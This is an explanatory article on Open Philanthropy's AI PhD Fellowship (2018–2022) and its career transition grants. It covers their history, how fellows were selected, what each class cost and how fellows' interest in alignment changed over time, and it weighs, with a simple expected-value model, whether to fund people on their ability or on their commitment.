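# Open Philanthropy's AI PhD fellowship and its career transition grants

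## The two programs and how they developed

Open Philanthropy, an American foundation renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has funded individuals through the Open Phil AI Fellowship and the career development and transition funding program, hoping they would later help reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The AI Fellowship paid for PhD study in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. It selected five annual classes of fellows between 2018 and 2022. The other program began in about 2020 and still runs. Its transition grants pay for degrees, internships, independent study or a few months of looking for a new line of work. They also cover threats other than AI, chiefly engineered or natural pandemics.

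Open Philanthropy chose its AI fellows from strong machine learning students who were interested in where AI was heading. Its transition grants go to people who already want to work on catastrophic risks and need money to move into that work. The two programs are easy to confuse. When a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum described the fellows as early-career AI safety researchers, Catherine Olsson, who worked on Open Philanthropy's technical AI program, replied that most of them were not.

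### The funder

Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Good Ventures, the philanthropic organization of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to the EA Forum's history of the organization, Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell started it as a joint project in late 2011. It took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017 and dropped the word "Project" around the end of 2019. It is now called Coefficient Giving. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it changed its name because its number of donors was growing, and donors other than Good Ventures provided over $200 million of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025.

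The foundation began funding work on AI risk in 2015. It said then, and repeated when announcing its fellows, that AI might eventually change human civilization as much as the agricultural or industrial revolutions had. It thought AI would most likely bring large improvements in human welfare, but it also saw significant risks. Very few other philanthropists took the subject seriously at the time. Coefficient Giving now describes that early spending as highly speculative and says it was limited by a lack of talent and strategic clarity. There were few established groups to support, so the foundation put most of the money into talent pipelines and young research centers.

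Both programs grew out of that situation and were small for a foundation of this size. The amounts Open Philanthropy lists for the five fellowship classes total about $8.7 million, with each class's funding spread over several years. In 2025 alone the foundation gave $157 million to technical AI safety.

### Alignment research, AI safety and bets on people

Open Philanthropy defined AI alignment for AI Fellowship applicants as the problem of building systems that "robustly try to do what their designers intended", including systems that far surpass those designers at most kinds of task. Because the definition concerns what a system tries to do, a system that attempts the right thing but fails for lack of skill is not misaligned in this sense. Because it includes systems more capable than their designers, a method that works only while people can outthink the machine would not solve the whole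 problem.

To find research topics, the foundation imagined very powerful AI systems built with methods already in common use, asked how they might be misaligned, and looked for work that would make such failures less likely. Its technical advisors and other researchers suggested topics, many of which fell into three categories.

- **Reward learning** deals with goals that are too complicated to write down. A programmer can specify what counts as winning at Go. An instruction to maximize the money in a bank account is also easy to specify, but a very capable system could follow it by committing crimes. Researchers therefore look for ways in which a system could learn what people want.
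- **Reliability** concerns what a trained system does in situations unlike those in its training data, including situations that an adversary has set up to mislead it.
- **Interpretability** covers tools for inspecting the inner workings of a trained model, so that people can judge whether and why to trust it.

Open Philanthropy did not confine applicants to this list and encouraged proposals on other subjects.

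AI safety is broader than alignment research. It also includes testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting against misuse, and AI governance, meaning the laws, policies and institutions that affect how companies and states develop AI. Lawyers can work in AI safety without doing alignment research, and some have received transition grants.

Field-building is spending that aims to increase the number or quality of people working in a field, without buying any particular result. Open Philanthropy calls this "capacity-building". Its *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* lists training and mentorship programs, events, groups, magazines and podcasts among its examples.

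The AI Fellowship was both field-building and a bet on individuals. A bet on an individual is the narrower of the two: the funder justifies a grant by what one person may do later, when that person has no project to propose and little or no record in the field. A conference on alignment, by contrast, is field-building without a bet on anyone in particular. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2018) gave the fellows a "broad mandate" to decide which research was most valuable and to act on their own judgment. It also aimed to build a community among them through gatherings once or twice a year. The program could therefore succeed through the results of one or two people or by drawing a larger group into the subject, and an evaluator has to look for both.

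The programs were unusual for Open Philanthropy because they used open calls for applications. Open Philanthropy said that it almost never funded unsolicited proposals, and it found most of its grants through its own searching and networking. An open call lets people apply whom the staff have never met. This matters a lot when funding people without a track record, since they are unlikely to turn up in a search for promising projects.

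### From two scholarships to five classes

In 2018 the foundation supported PhD-level and other degree students in AI in two ways. The smaller was a pair of scholarships, totaling about $159,000 over two years, which covered two AI researchers' tuition, fees, living costs and travel during their degrees. The grant text, which appears in Longterm Wiki's *AI Scholarships*, describes them as part of an effort to grow technical AI safety by supporting "value-aligned and qualified early-career researchers". "Value-aligned" here means that the researchers shared the funder's concerns. In that respect the scholarships look more like the later transition grants than the AI Fellowship, although they came from Daniel Dewey, the staff member who investigated the first fellowship class.

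The May 2018 class had seven members, whose research covered a wide range of topics. Aditi Raghunathan at Stanford wanted to make machine learning systems provably reliable, and Felix Berkenkamp in Zurich was working on safety guarantees for robots that learn. Ruth Fong at Oxford studied the internal representations of neural networks. Their work fits the foundation's headings of reliability and interpretability, but the class also included Noam Brown, who had built the first program to beat top human players at no-limit poker, and Jon Gauthier, who was modeling how people acquire language.

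Further classes followed every spring. The May 2019 class had eight students (Open Philanthropy, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, 2019), and the May 2020 class had ten (Open Philanthropy, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, 2020). The size of the April 2021 class is uncertain because Open Philanthropy gave the number of fellows as four in its announcement but named five. The April 2022 class had eleven, which brings the total to 41 if all five people named in 2021 count.

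| Date | AI Fellowship | Early-career funding, later transition grants |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | First class: 7 fellows | |
| May 2019 | 8 fellows | |
| 2020 | 10 fellows (May) | Program begins, mainly for graduate study |
| April 2021 | 5 fellows named | |
| April 2022 | 11 fellows, the last class listed | |
| Apparently by September 2023 | No new class | New name; later-career people now eligible |
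| 2026 | No new class | Open to applications at any time |

The fellows' descriptions of their work changed over these years. None of the seven profiles from 2018 contains the word "align" in any form, but seven of the eleven in Open Philanthropy's announcement of the 2022 class do. Lauro Langosco, a student at Cambridge, gave AI alignment as his primary research interest, and Erik Jenner, who was about to start at Berkeley, wanted alignment techniques that could scale to arbitrarily powerful systems.

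This measure is crude, because one of the seven uses the word loosely, to mean matching machine reasoning to human reasoning, and because the term had become far more common among machine learning students generally by 2022. Part of the change also came from outside Open Philanthropy. Five of the 2022 fellows had won awards from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, and the institute paid half of their funding. These awards, described in the institute's *PhD Fellows*, are for students who plan to work on AI existential safety, which means preventing AI from destroying humanity or its prospects. Four of those five fellows are among the seven. Even so, the description of the fellows as mostly not safety researchers fits the class of 2018 much better than the class of 2022.

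### The end of the AI Fellowship

As of November 2025, the foundation's grants database listed no class after 2022. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have announced that the program was over, or to have published a reason or an evaluation of what the fellowship had achieved.

The end of the fellowship can still be dated roughly, because applications opened each autumn. UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020) carried the call in October 2020. Asya Bergal posted the last known call, *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021), to a mailing list for women in machine learning on October 15, 2021. It offered up to five years of support and set a deadline two weeks later. On the same schedule, a call for a 2023 class would have gone out in October 2022, but none is known. The foundation therefore probably decided to end the fellowship, or let it lapse, between the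 spring of 2022 and the following spring.

Money is the obvious possible explanation. Berger reports in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that the foundation's assets lost almost half their value in 2022, and that it was reconsidering how much to spend on longtermist work, which aims to improve the very long-run future and included work on AI risk. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and another large funder of the same causes collapsed with it. Open Philanthropy then paused new longtermist funding, a decision that a summary on Longterm Wiki attributes to the collapse and the falling price of Meta's shares.

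The timing fits only partly. A call in October would have come before the pause, so if the foundation had decided by then not to issue one, the collapse of FTX cannot be the reason. The stock market had started falling earlier, and by the middle of the year this had led the foundation to cut its planned spending on global health. But Berger also writes that longtermist grantmaking expanded significantly in 2022. No public source connects the missing class to any of these events.

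Berger's review does not mention the AI Fellowship, but this is only weak evidence that the foundation had quietly dropped it. Karnofsky's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* also omits the fellowship, even though 2018 was the year of its first class. So does Karnofsky and Berger's *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, written when the program was clearly still running. The fellowship was too small to figure in reviews of an organization giving away hundreds of millions of dollars.

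Its size may also help explain why no evaluation appeared. By the end of 2018, the foundation had written internal reviews of only two of its programs, criminal justice and farm animal welfare, and Karnofsky said its unit for measuring impact was at an early stage.

Payments continued after the fellowship stopped taking new classes. The foundation planned to support the 2022 fellows over five years, and one of them, Cassidy Laidlaw, deferred his start until 2023. Under that plan, the last payments would go out in 2027 or 2028.

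Open Philanthropy has closed two separate programs with similar names, the Century Fellowship and the Technology Policy Fellowship. The reasons it gave for closing the Century Fellowship in September 2023 apply only to that program.

### From early-career funding to transition grants

By the time the fellowship stopped, the foundation could also fund PhDs in machine learning through a second program, *Early-career funding for individuals interested in improving the long-term future*, which it had launched in 2020. The program primarily funded graduate study, but it could also pay for other one-off steps that would build a person's skills and credentials. Applicants had to be early in their careers. According to the *List of EA funding opportunities*, people who qualified for the foundation's existing program on biosecurity careers had to apply there instead.

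In practice, the grants funded more than degrees from the start. The earliest dated grant in Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* went to Cecil Abungu, a constitutional lawyer, in early 2020. It paid for a year of moving into AI governance, split evenly between a legal research institute and a research center in Cambridge. His second grant, in late 2021, supported a PhD.

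The foundation later changed the program's rules to match this practice. It still used the name "early-career funding" in its review of 2021. The present name, career development and transition funding, appears on the Century Fellowship page, which seems to have been written before that fellowship closed in September 2023. Open Philanthropy's *Career development and transition funding* says the name changed because the foundation decided to include people later in their careers. The foundation also stated that it would fund unpaid internships, independent study, professional certificates and periods of exploration, and it merged the biosecurity scholarships into the program.

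The resulting program is much broader than the AI Fellowship was. Coefficient Giving's examples of possible applicants are a final-year undergraduate heading for a machine learning PhD, a management consultant who wants three months to explore other work, and a professor who wants a year's sabbatical to find a way into AI safety. The undergraduate might once have applied to the AI Fellowship, which took incoming PhD students as well as current ones. Transition grants probably replaced the fellowship for some students, but their recipients do not form a yearly class of people who meet and learn about one another's work. Coefficient Giving also asks applicants for a plan to reduce catastrophic risk, which a talented machine learning student with only a general interest in the subject may not have.

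As of July 2026, the program was accepting applications at any time, from any country and at any career stage. The training organization BlueDot Impact helped assess applications for several weeks from May. The Future of Life Institute, which co-funded the last fellowship class, will not take applications for its own fellowships in the fall of 2026 while it reconsiders their direction.

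## Why fund a person who has no alignment results yet

Open Philanthropy's fellowship funded people rather than alignment projects that it had chosen itself, and left the choice of research to them. It told applicants that its basic aim was to let excellent researchers "think through for themselves" which work was most valuable, both alone and as part of a community. It also warned them not to take its list of example topics too seriously. The staff had picked papers they had read or a researcher had suggested, and they thought the selection leaned too heavily towards recent papers, deep learning and authors they had talked to. They expected the fellows to find lines of work very different from those listed.

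Letting fellows choose their own research is attractive when experts disagree about which research agenda is right, as they did in 2018. Some alignment researchers studied failures in existing machine learning systems because they expected advanced systems to work in much the same way. Others, notably at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, thought the field first needed better mathematical foundations. A funder that pays for a five-year project on either side commits itself to its present guess, whereas a fellow can drop a failing line of work in the second year and will probably be better at judging research by then.

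The foundation already preferred to give this way. Karnofsky (2017), in *Projects, People and Processes*, pointed out that donors usually know less about a field than their program staff, who know less than the grantees. If donors insist on judging every project themselves, the staff tend to recommend grants that are easy to justify, even when they think others are better. Karnofsky and Cari Tuna, who approved the foundation's grants, therefore looked for people who would "make decisions as we would, if we had more expertise, context and time".

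This argument applies only partly to students. An experienced program officer knows things about a field that the donor does not. New PhD students may well have known more about machine learning than the foundation's staff, but most of them probably knew less about alignment, so the foundation was relying on what they would learn later.

Karnofsky also saw dangers in betting on people. He thought people were very hard to evaluate, and his experience of hiring suggested that the only good way to judge someone was to work with them for a long time. He also warned that a funder who simply backs the most impressive people will probably end up supporting fields that are already popular. The AI Fellowship ran this risk because machine learning was extremely popular by 2018.

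Even when a grant was mainly a bet on a person, Karnofsky wanted an outline of their plans, to check whether they shared Open Philanthropy's goals and whether the money would help. After that, the foundation usually attached no conditions. It was also trying out a rule of thumb for its own program officers. Karnofsky and Tuna wanted to understand and be excited by at least half of an officer's grants, and to see how another 40% might be exciting. They would take the last 10% on trust if the possible damage was manageable. The AI Fellowship required more trust than that, since nobody could outline five years of research that the fellows were meant to choose as they went.

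### Betting on ability and betting on commitment

A funder who wants more good alignment researchers can bet on ability, funding people with proven technical skill and hoping they turn to alignment. It can also bet on commitment, funding people who have already decided to work on alignment and hoping they prove good at it.

On the EA Forum, Catherine Olsson answered a commenter who thought funders should support PhD students in AI safety more generally. Funders already paid for several small groups, including the AI fellows. The commenter reasoned that the worldwide pool of safety-oriented PhD students included those groups, so it had to be stronger in total, and judged it not much weaker on average. Olsson replied that most of the fellows were not AI safety researchers, so the pool did not include them. Even if it had, she wrote, the claim about averages would need much more evidence. The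 commenter answered that if the fellows were not expected to do safety research, the justification for funding them was apparently "quite different", and dropped them from the argument.

The commenter was right that the justification was different, but read too much into Olsson's reply. She described the fellows as they were, without discussing what Open Philanthropy expected of them later. Open Philanthropy had chosen the 2018 class partly because its members were interested in building their research around AI's long-term effects. That would be an odd criterion if the foundation expected them to carry on exactly as before. Olsson said she was not giving the whole case for the program, and the foundation does not appear to have published how many fellows it hoped would turn to alignment.

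With the fellows excluded, the commenter compared the remaining groups and found three other grantees "more aligned though less qualified and supervised". Funders who bet on commitment often face this trade-off. The Future of Life Institute makes this bet with its *Technical PhD Fellowships*, as does Open Philanthropy with its transition grants. Both funders expect applicants to have already decided to work on catastrophic risks. The two bets can overlap, as they did for the five members of the 2022 class who also held the institute's awards.

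### A formula for comparing the bets

The worth of either bet can be written as a product of three quantities:

**Expected value = chance of entering the field × chance of contributing once in it × value of the contribution**

Expected value is the average result the funder would get by making the same bet many times. The formula includes everything the person achieves, so an evaluator has to subtract what would have happened without the grant.

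A funder may bet on an applicant's ability, as with a machine learning student who has excellent papers and a general interest in AI's long-term effects, or on their commitment, as with a career changer who is determined to work on alignment but has little technical record.

| Invented inputs | Bet on ability | Bet on commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of entering the field | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of contributing once in it | 40% | 8% |
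| Value of a contribution | 100 | 100 |
| **Expected value** | **8** | **6.4** |

The student is the better bet at a 20% chance of entering the field, but the career changer is better if that chance is below 16%. The funder can judge the student's technical skill by reading their papers and asking their supervisor, but it has much less evidence about whether the student will change research topic in three years. If the true chance could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, the expected value of funding the student could be anywhere from 2 to 20, and the funder cannot tell which bet is better.

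Among the career changer's inputs, the chance of contributing matters most. Raising it from 8% to 10% would be enough to match the student. More commitment would help less, because even an applicant who was certain to enter the field would only match the student.

The value of a contribution could outweigh both of these. Open Philanthropy suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of what philanthropy achieves, and it called its approach hits-based giving. Suppose the student's contribution would be worth 500 instead of 100. The student would then be the better bet if their chance of entering the field were above 3.2%. This is probably the best argument for funding people like the 2018 class, but it assumes that the funder can tell from someone's work on other subjects whether they might have an exceptional effect on alignment.

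Cost can also change the ranking. The 2018 class cost about $178,000 per fellow over five years. If the career changer needs half as much, the funder can support two such people for the price of one student, with a combined expected value of 12.8.

Both people in the example will probably contribute nothing. The student has an 8% chance of success, but Open Philanthropy said it would support work more than 90% likely to fail. If all 41 fellows had had the same odds as this student, about eight would have entered the field and three would have contributed. A class of seven would have had a 56% chance of producing no contributors, assuming the fellows' careers did not affect one another. One disappointing class is therefore very weak evidence against such a program.

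The funder hoped that the fellows would influence one another. When a funder bets on ability, its money has to raise the chance that the person enters the field. Paying a student's tuition does not obviously do that, but meeting other people who take the problem seriously might. Someone funded for their commitment is mostly persuaded already, and the money has to help them gain skills through a degree, a course or time to study.

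Some survey evidence suggests that this kind of contact matters. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), Asya Bergal describes a 2023 survey in which her team at Coefficient Giving questioned people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Of 329 respondents, 25% listed a university group among the four most important influences on their careers, and 60% listed at least one program or organization that the team was funding, though only 4% named Open Philanthropy itself. Because the survey covered people who had entered the field or were close to it, it cannot show how many others attended the same groups and then did something else. A funder needs that number to estimate the chance that someone who attends will enter the field.

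### Funding projects or proven researchers instead

A funder can't be sure that a student will enter the field or contribute to it, whereas a researcher with good alignment results has already done both. A well-defined project also gives the funder something to check. It isn't obvious why a foundation should take a risk on students when it could fund either of these instead.

Open Philanthropy funded people without alignment results partly because it had found few established groups to support when it began working on AI risk. Coefficient Giving also argues that ideas with strong evidence and obvious appeal probably have funding already, so a funder can often add more by backing uncertain ones. This argument supports the transition grants better than the AI Fellowship, because strong machine learning students at leading universities can usually find other funding, while a management consultant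 who wants three months to explore AI safety is unlikely to.

Bergal gives another reason, which she calls the naive case for such work. Someone who recruits one equally talented friend into the field for life almost doubles their own impact. The argument depends on how easy people are to persuade and how good the recruiter's own research would have been. She admits she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work. Her impression of 2021, when she split her time between them, was that grants to develop people did several times as much good as grants for technical research, perhaps ten times. But she thinks opportunities in technical research have improved significantly since then, which makes the objection stronger now than when the fellows were chosen. Her view is well informed but hardly neutral, since her team gave away over $150 million for this purpose in 2025.

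More systematic evidence comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research, typically gave grants of three to five years for specific projects and was unforgiving of failure at renewal. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private nonprofit, selected "people, not projects". It usually appointed scientists for five years, let them change direction and was lenient at the first review. Those who lost their appointments kept some funding for another two years.

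The three economists studied 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. They had no list of the runners-up, so they built a comparison group from 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who got most of their later funding elsewhere, especially from NIH. They left out people with no close counterpart in the other group, leaving 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prize winners. They gave more weight to prize winners who had looked like plausible HHMI candidates, then compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

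By their preferred estimate, an HHMI appointment raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and output of papers among the most cited 1% by 97%. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before. Merely picking rising stars would not obviously explain these extra failures, which fit better with the idea that freedom led people to take more risks.

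However, HHMI did not choose its scientists at random. As Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge, its judges may have been good at spotting people who would have done original work anyway. The estimated effect also depends on the method. For the most cited papers, a simple comparison of changes over time gives an increase of 44%, while a cross-sectional comparison that ignores how HHMI chose people gives 162%. HHMI scientists also had more money, and they did not publish more papers per dollar. The science blog Nintil calls the reported effect "perhaps too good to be true" and notes that HHMI concentrates on a narrow elite.

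Even if the estimate is right, it supports only half the case for the AI Fellowship. Most HHMI scientists had excellent records and were close to a tenure decision when they were appointed. Their success suggests that proven researchers do better work with more freedom, but it doesn't show that a funder can pick out future researchers before they have results in the field.

The prize winners are the closer parallel, because their juries also chose people rather than projects, and chose them at the very start of their independent careers. The economists excluded 45 of the 393 winners as implausible HHMI candidates, mostly because they had published nothing influential since setting up their laboratories. Those 45 had finished their training and impressed a panel of senior scientists, so a panel choosing among PhD students, most of whom have not yet tried the subject, should expect to be wrong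 more often.

### The risk of speeding up AI capabilities

Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more powerful, and it needs many of the same skills as alignment research. A funder that supports gifted machine learning students and lets them choose their own topics may therefore help speed up the technology it worries about. Some fellows later did capabilities research.

The formula can account for this by subtracting the expected harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the grant creates a 40% chance that the student in the example advances capabilities when they otherwise wouldn't have. The grant's expected value then falls to zero if the harm from that advance is 20, a fifth of the value of a successful contribution to alignment.

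But 40% is surely far too high for fellows who were already doing PhDs in machine learning at places like Stanford and Oxford. Most of those who later worked on capabilities would probably have done so without the grant. If the true figure is 4%, the harm would have to reach 200 to cancel the benefit. This is a good reply to the objection, but if the money had so little influence on the fellows who went into capabilities, it may have had just as little on those who went into alignment.

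People committed to safety can also end up working for AI companies, and there is disagreement about whether this counts as a success. Bergal included company employees in her survey of people doing valuable work or likely to do it. One of her success stories is a former director of Harvard's AI safety student group whom several people persuaded to join OpenAI. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The case for AI safety capacity building work* hoped that recent recruitment efforts would produce few new employees for AI companies, and called that "a plus not a minus". They disagree about whether safety-minded staff change how a company behaves or mainly help it move faster. Bergal accepts that capacity-building can do harm, but expects it to be very positive on average when done by thoughtful people who know the field well.

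The objection is more serious for the AI Fellowship than for transition grants. A fellow who loses interest in safety is still an excellent machine learning researcher who could make AI systems more powerful, while a lawyer who moves into AI governance does not have the skills to do so.

### Whether a PhD takes too long

When Open Philanthropy was recruiting fellows, it saw a reasonable chance that AI systems would become much more capable than humans "in the next few decades". Five years of training would take up only a small part of that time. The training is much harder to justify for someone who expects such systems within a few years. A student who starts a five-year PhD in autumn 2026 will finish in 2031, perhaps after companies and governments have made the decisions that the research was supposed to inform.

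Delay can change which of the two bets is better. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the student's work will come too late, but only a 10% chance that the work of the career changer, who needs six months of funding, will. The expected value of the bet on ability then falls from 8 to 4, while that of the bet on commitment falls only from 6.4 to about 5.8, so the bet on commitment is now better.

The delay is shorter than this for many real fellows, because PhD students publish throughout their degrees and several fellows were well into theirs when they joined. Open Philanthropy listed Adam Gleave, from the 2022 class, as a fifth-year student. People can also leave early if something more urgent comes up. Bergal gives the example of Marius Hobbhahn, who began a machine learning PhD to prepare for work on AI safety. He paused it, joined a research training program in early 2023 and then founded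 Apollo, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior.

The HHMI study is less encouraging, because the scientists with more freedom did not outperform the comparison group until four or five years after their appointments. They already ran laboratories, so students would probably need longer. A funder who thinks there are only a few years left should therefore be doubtful about open-ended exploration as well as PhDs.

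Funders have not settled whether PhDs are too slow. The Future of Life Institute was still taking applications for its PhD fellowships in November 2025. It announced a pause for 2026, but not necessarily because it now considers PhDs too slow. Career transition grants are still open to future PhD students.

In 2026 the case for funding people rests more on shorter routes into the field. One of Bergal's examples is a college student who had three weeks to learn the material for a machine learning bootcamp, taught at it, and then interned at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Another person she quotes would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, but became useful "much faster" with a career development grant from Coefficient Giving and a fellowship in AI governance. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* added that people should be prepared now because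 donors connected with the AI company Anthropic would, the commenter expected, bring much more money into AI safety very soon, and good opportunities to spend it would then be scarce.

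## How PhD fellows were selected and what they were offered

In October 2021, students had two weeks to apply for what became the last class of the AI Fellowship. Letters of recommendation were due a week after applications, on November 5, and Open Philanthropy announced the class about five months later, in April 2022.

According to the 2020 call on UCSB GradPost, full-time PhD students in any country could apply and could work on any topic within AI. Incoming students were also eligible, and Michael Janner from the first class was about to start at Berkeley. Most universities admit doctoral students in winter or spring, so incoming students who applied for the fellowship in October often wouldn't have known where they would study the following year. Only six of the 41 fellows hadn't begun their PhDs when Open Philanthropy announced their class.

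Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the questions on the application form, the number of reference letters it required or any account of interviews. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people, has published more about how it selects its own PhD fellows. For its 2024 round, it asked for a CV, a two-page research proposal, two reference letters and answers to a few short questions. Its staff then reviewed the applications in two stages, with help from outside researchers where necessary. Open Philanthropy may have used a similar process, although requiring a fixed research proposal would have been odd in a program that let fellows choose their research.

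Open Philanthropy gave applicants a list of example topics that came partly from technical advisors at OpenAI, Google Brain and Stanford. Applicants did not have to follow the list, and about a third of the fellows described research outside its three main headings (reward learning, reliability and interpretability).

### The criteria and who applied them

In all five class announcements, Open Philanthropy said it chose fellows for their academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and desire to make AI's large, long-run effects a central focus of their work. It did not publish how its staff assessed these qualities or how much weight each carried.

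The calls for applications were worded a little differently. The 2020 call did not mention careful reasoning, and it asked for an interest in making good outcomes from transformative AI more likely, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. In 2021 the foundation wanted students who would make AI's long-term impacts "a focus" of their work, a slightly weaker demand than a central focus.

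None of these versions required an applicant to care about alignment, or even to worry about AI. Jared Quincy Davis, from the 2021 class, was motivated by a large-scale impact of AI, its potential to speed up technological progress. Ruth Fong did talk about reducing the risks of AI when she won her fellowship in 2018, but the failure she mentions in the University of Oxford's *DPhil student Ruth Fong selected as AI Fellow* is an AI system that reflects human biases. She hoped to reduce the risks partly by encouraging more diversity among the people who develop AI. Open Philanthropy asked for more agreement from the two students who received its separate AI scholarships in 2018, whom it called "value-aligned".

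Daniel Dewey was the grant investigator, the staff member responsible for looking into a grant, for the first four classes. Catherine Olsson shared the role with him in 2020. Open Philanthropy named no investigator for the 2022 class. Asya Bergal posted the call for applications that year, but she may not have chosen the fellows. It is also unclear whether the technical advisors or any other outside researchers read applications.

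### The five classes in numbers

The table combines the figures that Open Philanthropy published for 2018 through 2022 with those of Good Ventures, its main funder. The acceptance rates and costs per fellow are calculated by dividing these figures. Where the foundation said only that it had "more than" some number of applicants, the true acceptance rate is slightly lower than the one shown.

| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Total over five years | Acceptance rate | Cost per fellow |
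|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Over 180 | 7 | $1.245 million (first stated as $1.135 million) | 3.9% | $178,000 |
| 2019 | Over 175 | 8 | $2.325 million | 4.6% | $291,000 |
| 2020 | Over 380 | 10 | $2.3 million | 2.6% | $230,000 |
| 2021, according to Open Philanthropy | 397 | "Four", but five named | $1.0 million | 1.0% for four, 1.3% for five | $250,000 for four, $200,000 for five |
| 2021, according to Good Ventures | Over 397 | 5 | $1.3 million | 1.3% | $260,000 |
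| 2022 | Not stated | 11 | $1.84 million | Unknown | $167,000 |

The two accounts of the 2021 class differ. Good Ventures' version of the Open Philanthropy announcement lists five fellows and a total $300,000 higher than Open Philanthropy's. Neither organization appears to have explained the difference. If the higher figure is right, the program cost about $9.0 million in total, not $8.7 million.

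Open Philanthropy first put the 2018 total at $1.135 million and later reported a figure about 10% higher. It described its totals as estimates because tuition costs and exchange rates could change over five years, which may explain the difference.

The fellowship became much harder to win. About one applicant in 22 succeeded in 2019, and one in 79 in 2021 if that class had five members. Applications more than doubled between the 2019 and 2020 classes, but Open Philanthropy added only two places. A year later, it picked its smallest class from the largest applicant pool it ever reported.

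### What a fellowship paid for

The calls for the last three classes all offered the same amounts. Each year, a fellow received a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 for travel, equipment and other research expenses, and payment of tuition and fees. Funding normally ran to the end of the fifth year of the PhD. Students who joined at the start of their degrees could receive $250,000 plus tuition over five years. Someone chosen in the spring of their second year would get about three years of support, or $150,000 plus tuition.

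Much of the variation in cost per fellow came from how many years the fellows had left and what their universities charged. If the 2018 fellows had the same terms, their average of $178,000 would have paid for only about three and a half years each, even if none of it went to tuition. The 2019 class cost more, but that does not mean Open Philanthropy offered its members better terms.

By the 2021 call, the foundation was offering up to five years of support "with the possibility of renewal for subsequent years". This suits a student like Adam Gleave better than the old rule, which ended support after the fifth year of the PhD. He was already in his fifth year when Open Philanthropy announced the 2022 class, so the old rule would have paid him very little.

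The foundation also promised the first four classes gatherings once or twice a year, but left this promise out of its 2022 announcement.

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have required its AI fellows to keep working on a particular subject. The Cooperative AI Foundation, by contrast, renews its fellowships each year only if the fellow is still working on cooperative AI.

### Sharing the cost of five fellows

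Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute each provided half the funding for five members of the 2022 class: Usman Anwar, Cynthia Chen, Erik Jenner, Zhijing Jin and Johannes Treutlein. Open Philanthropy called them postdoctoral fellows in its announcement, but all five were current or incoming PhD students, and the institute lists them under its PhD program.

The two funders' fellowships offered almost the same terms. The institute's published terms cover tuition and fees for five years, $10,000 for research expenses and, at American, British and Canadian universities, a stipend of $40,000 a year. The two funders presumably split the cost of one full fellowship for each fellow. For a student on these terms, each funder would pay $25,000 a year plus half the tuition.

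Splitting the cost of five fellowships makes the 2022 class look cheaper than it was. The $1.84 million is probably Open Philanthropy's share alone. If so, Open Philanthropy paid for six fellowships in full and half of five others, the equivalent of eight and a half fellowships at about $216,000 each, which is close to the 2020 figure. On the same assumption, and if the five shared fellowships cost as much as the others, the institute would have added about $540,000.

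The institute's 2022 class had eight members, so more than half of them were also in Open Philanthropy's class. This is a large overlap for two funders with different criteria. The institute requires its fellows to plan research on AI existential safety, which it defines narrowly. Work that makes AI systems more capable in general, or that prevents lesser harms such as discrimination by software that predicts reoffending, qualifies only as part of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk. Neither funder appears to have said which of them chose first, or whether one considered the other's decisions.

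### What the fellows planned to study

Each class announcement includes a short profile of every fellow's research. The profiles are in the third person, so Open Philanthropy may have edited them, but they are the best available evidence of what fellows intended to work on when they started the program.

Two rules for counting these fellows give different totals. The strict rule counts profiles that name human values or the alignment of AI systems with people as part of the fellow's research. The wider rule, based on the foundation's own example topics, also counts profiles that mention learning people's preferences, making AI systems safe, reliable or robust, or making them easier to interpret or explain.

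| Class | Profiles | Strict rule | Wider rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 2019 | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| 2020 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 2021 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2022 | 11 | 6 | 11 |

Only four of the 30 fellows in the first four classes meet the strict rule. Smitha Milli (2019) wanted to build "value-aligned" systems that could learn what users prefer even when the users behave irrationally. Dan Hendrycks (2020) was building tasks to measure how well a model's behavior matched human values. Collin Burns (2021) wanted to make AI systems more trustworthy and aligned with human values. Tan Zhi-Xuan (2021) was developing ways to infer people's goals and values from models of how they reason.

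Under both rules, the 2022 class was closer to alignment than the 2018 class. The classes were small, so this could be chance, but a real change is much more likely. If the six profiles that meet the strict rule had been distributed at random among the 18 fellows of those two years, all six would have landed in the 2022 class only about 2.5% of the time.

It is less clear that the change came from Open Philanthropy's own selection. Four of the six also held the institute's fellowships, and the institute funds only people who plan to work on existential safety. Of the six 2022 fellows funded only by Open Philanthropy, two meet the strict rule, Cassidy Laidlaw and Lauro Langosco. Comparing these six with the class of 2018 by the same calculation gives a 19% probability of a gap this large by chance, which is weak evidence of any change.

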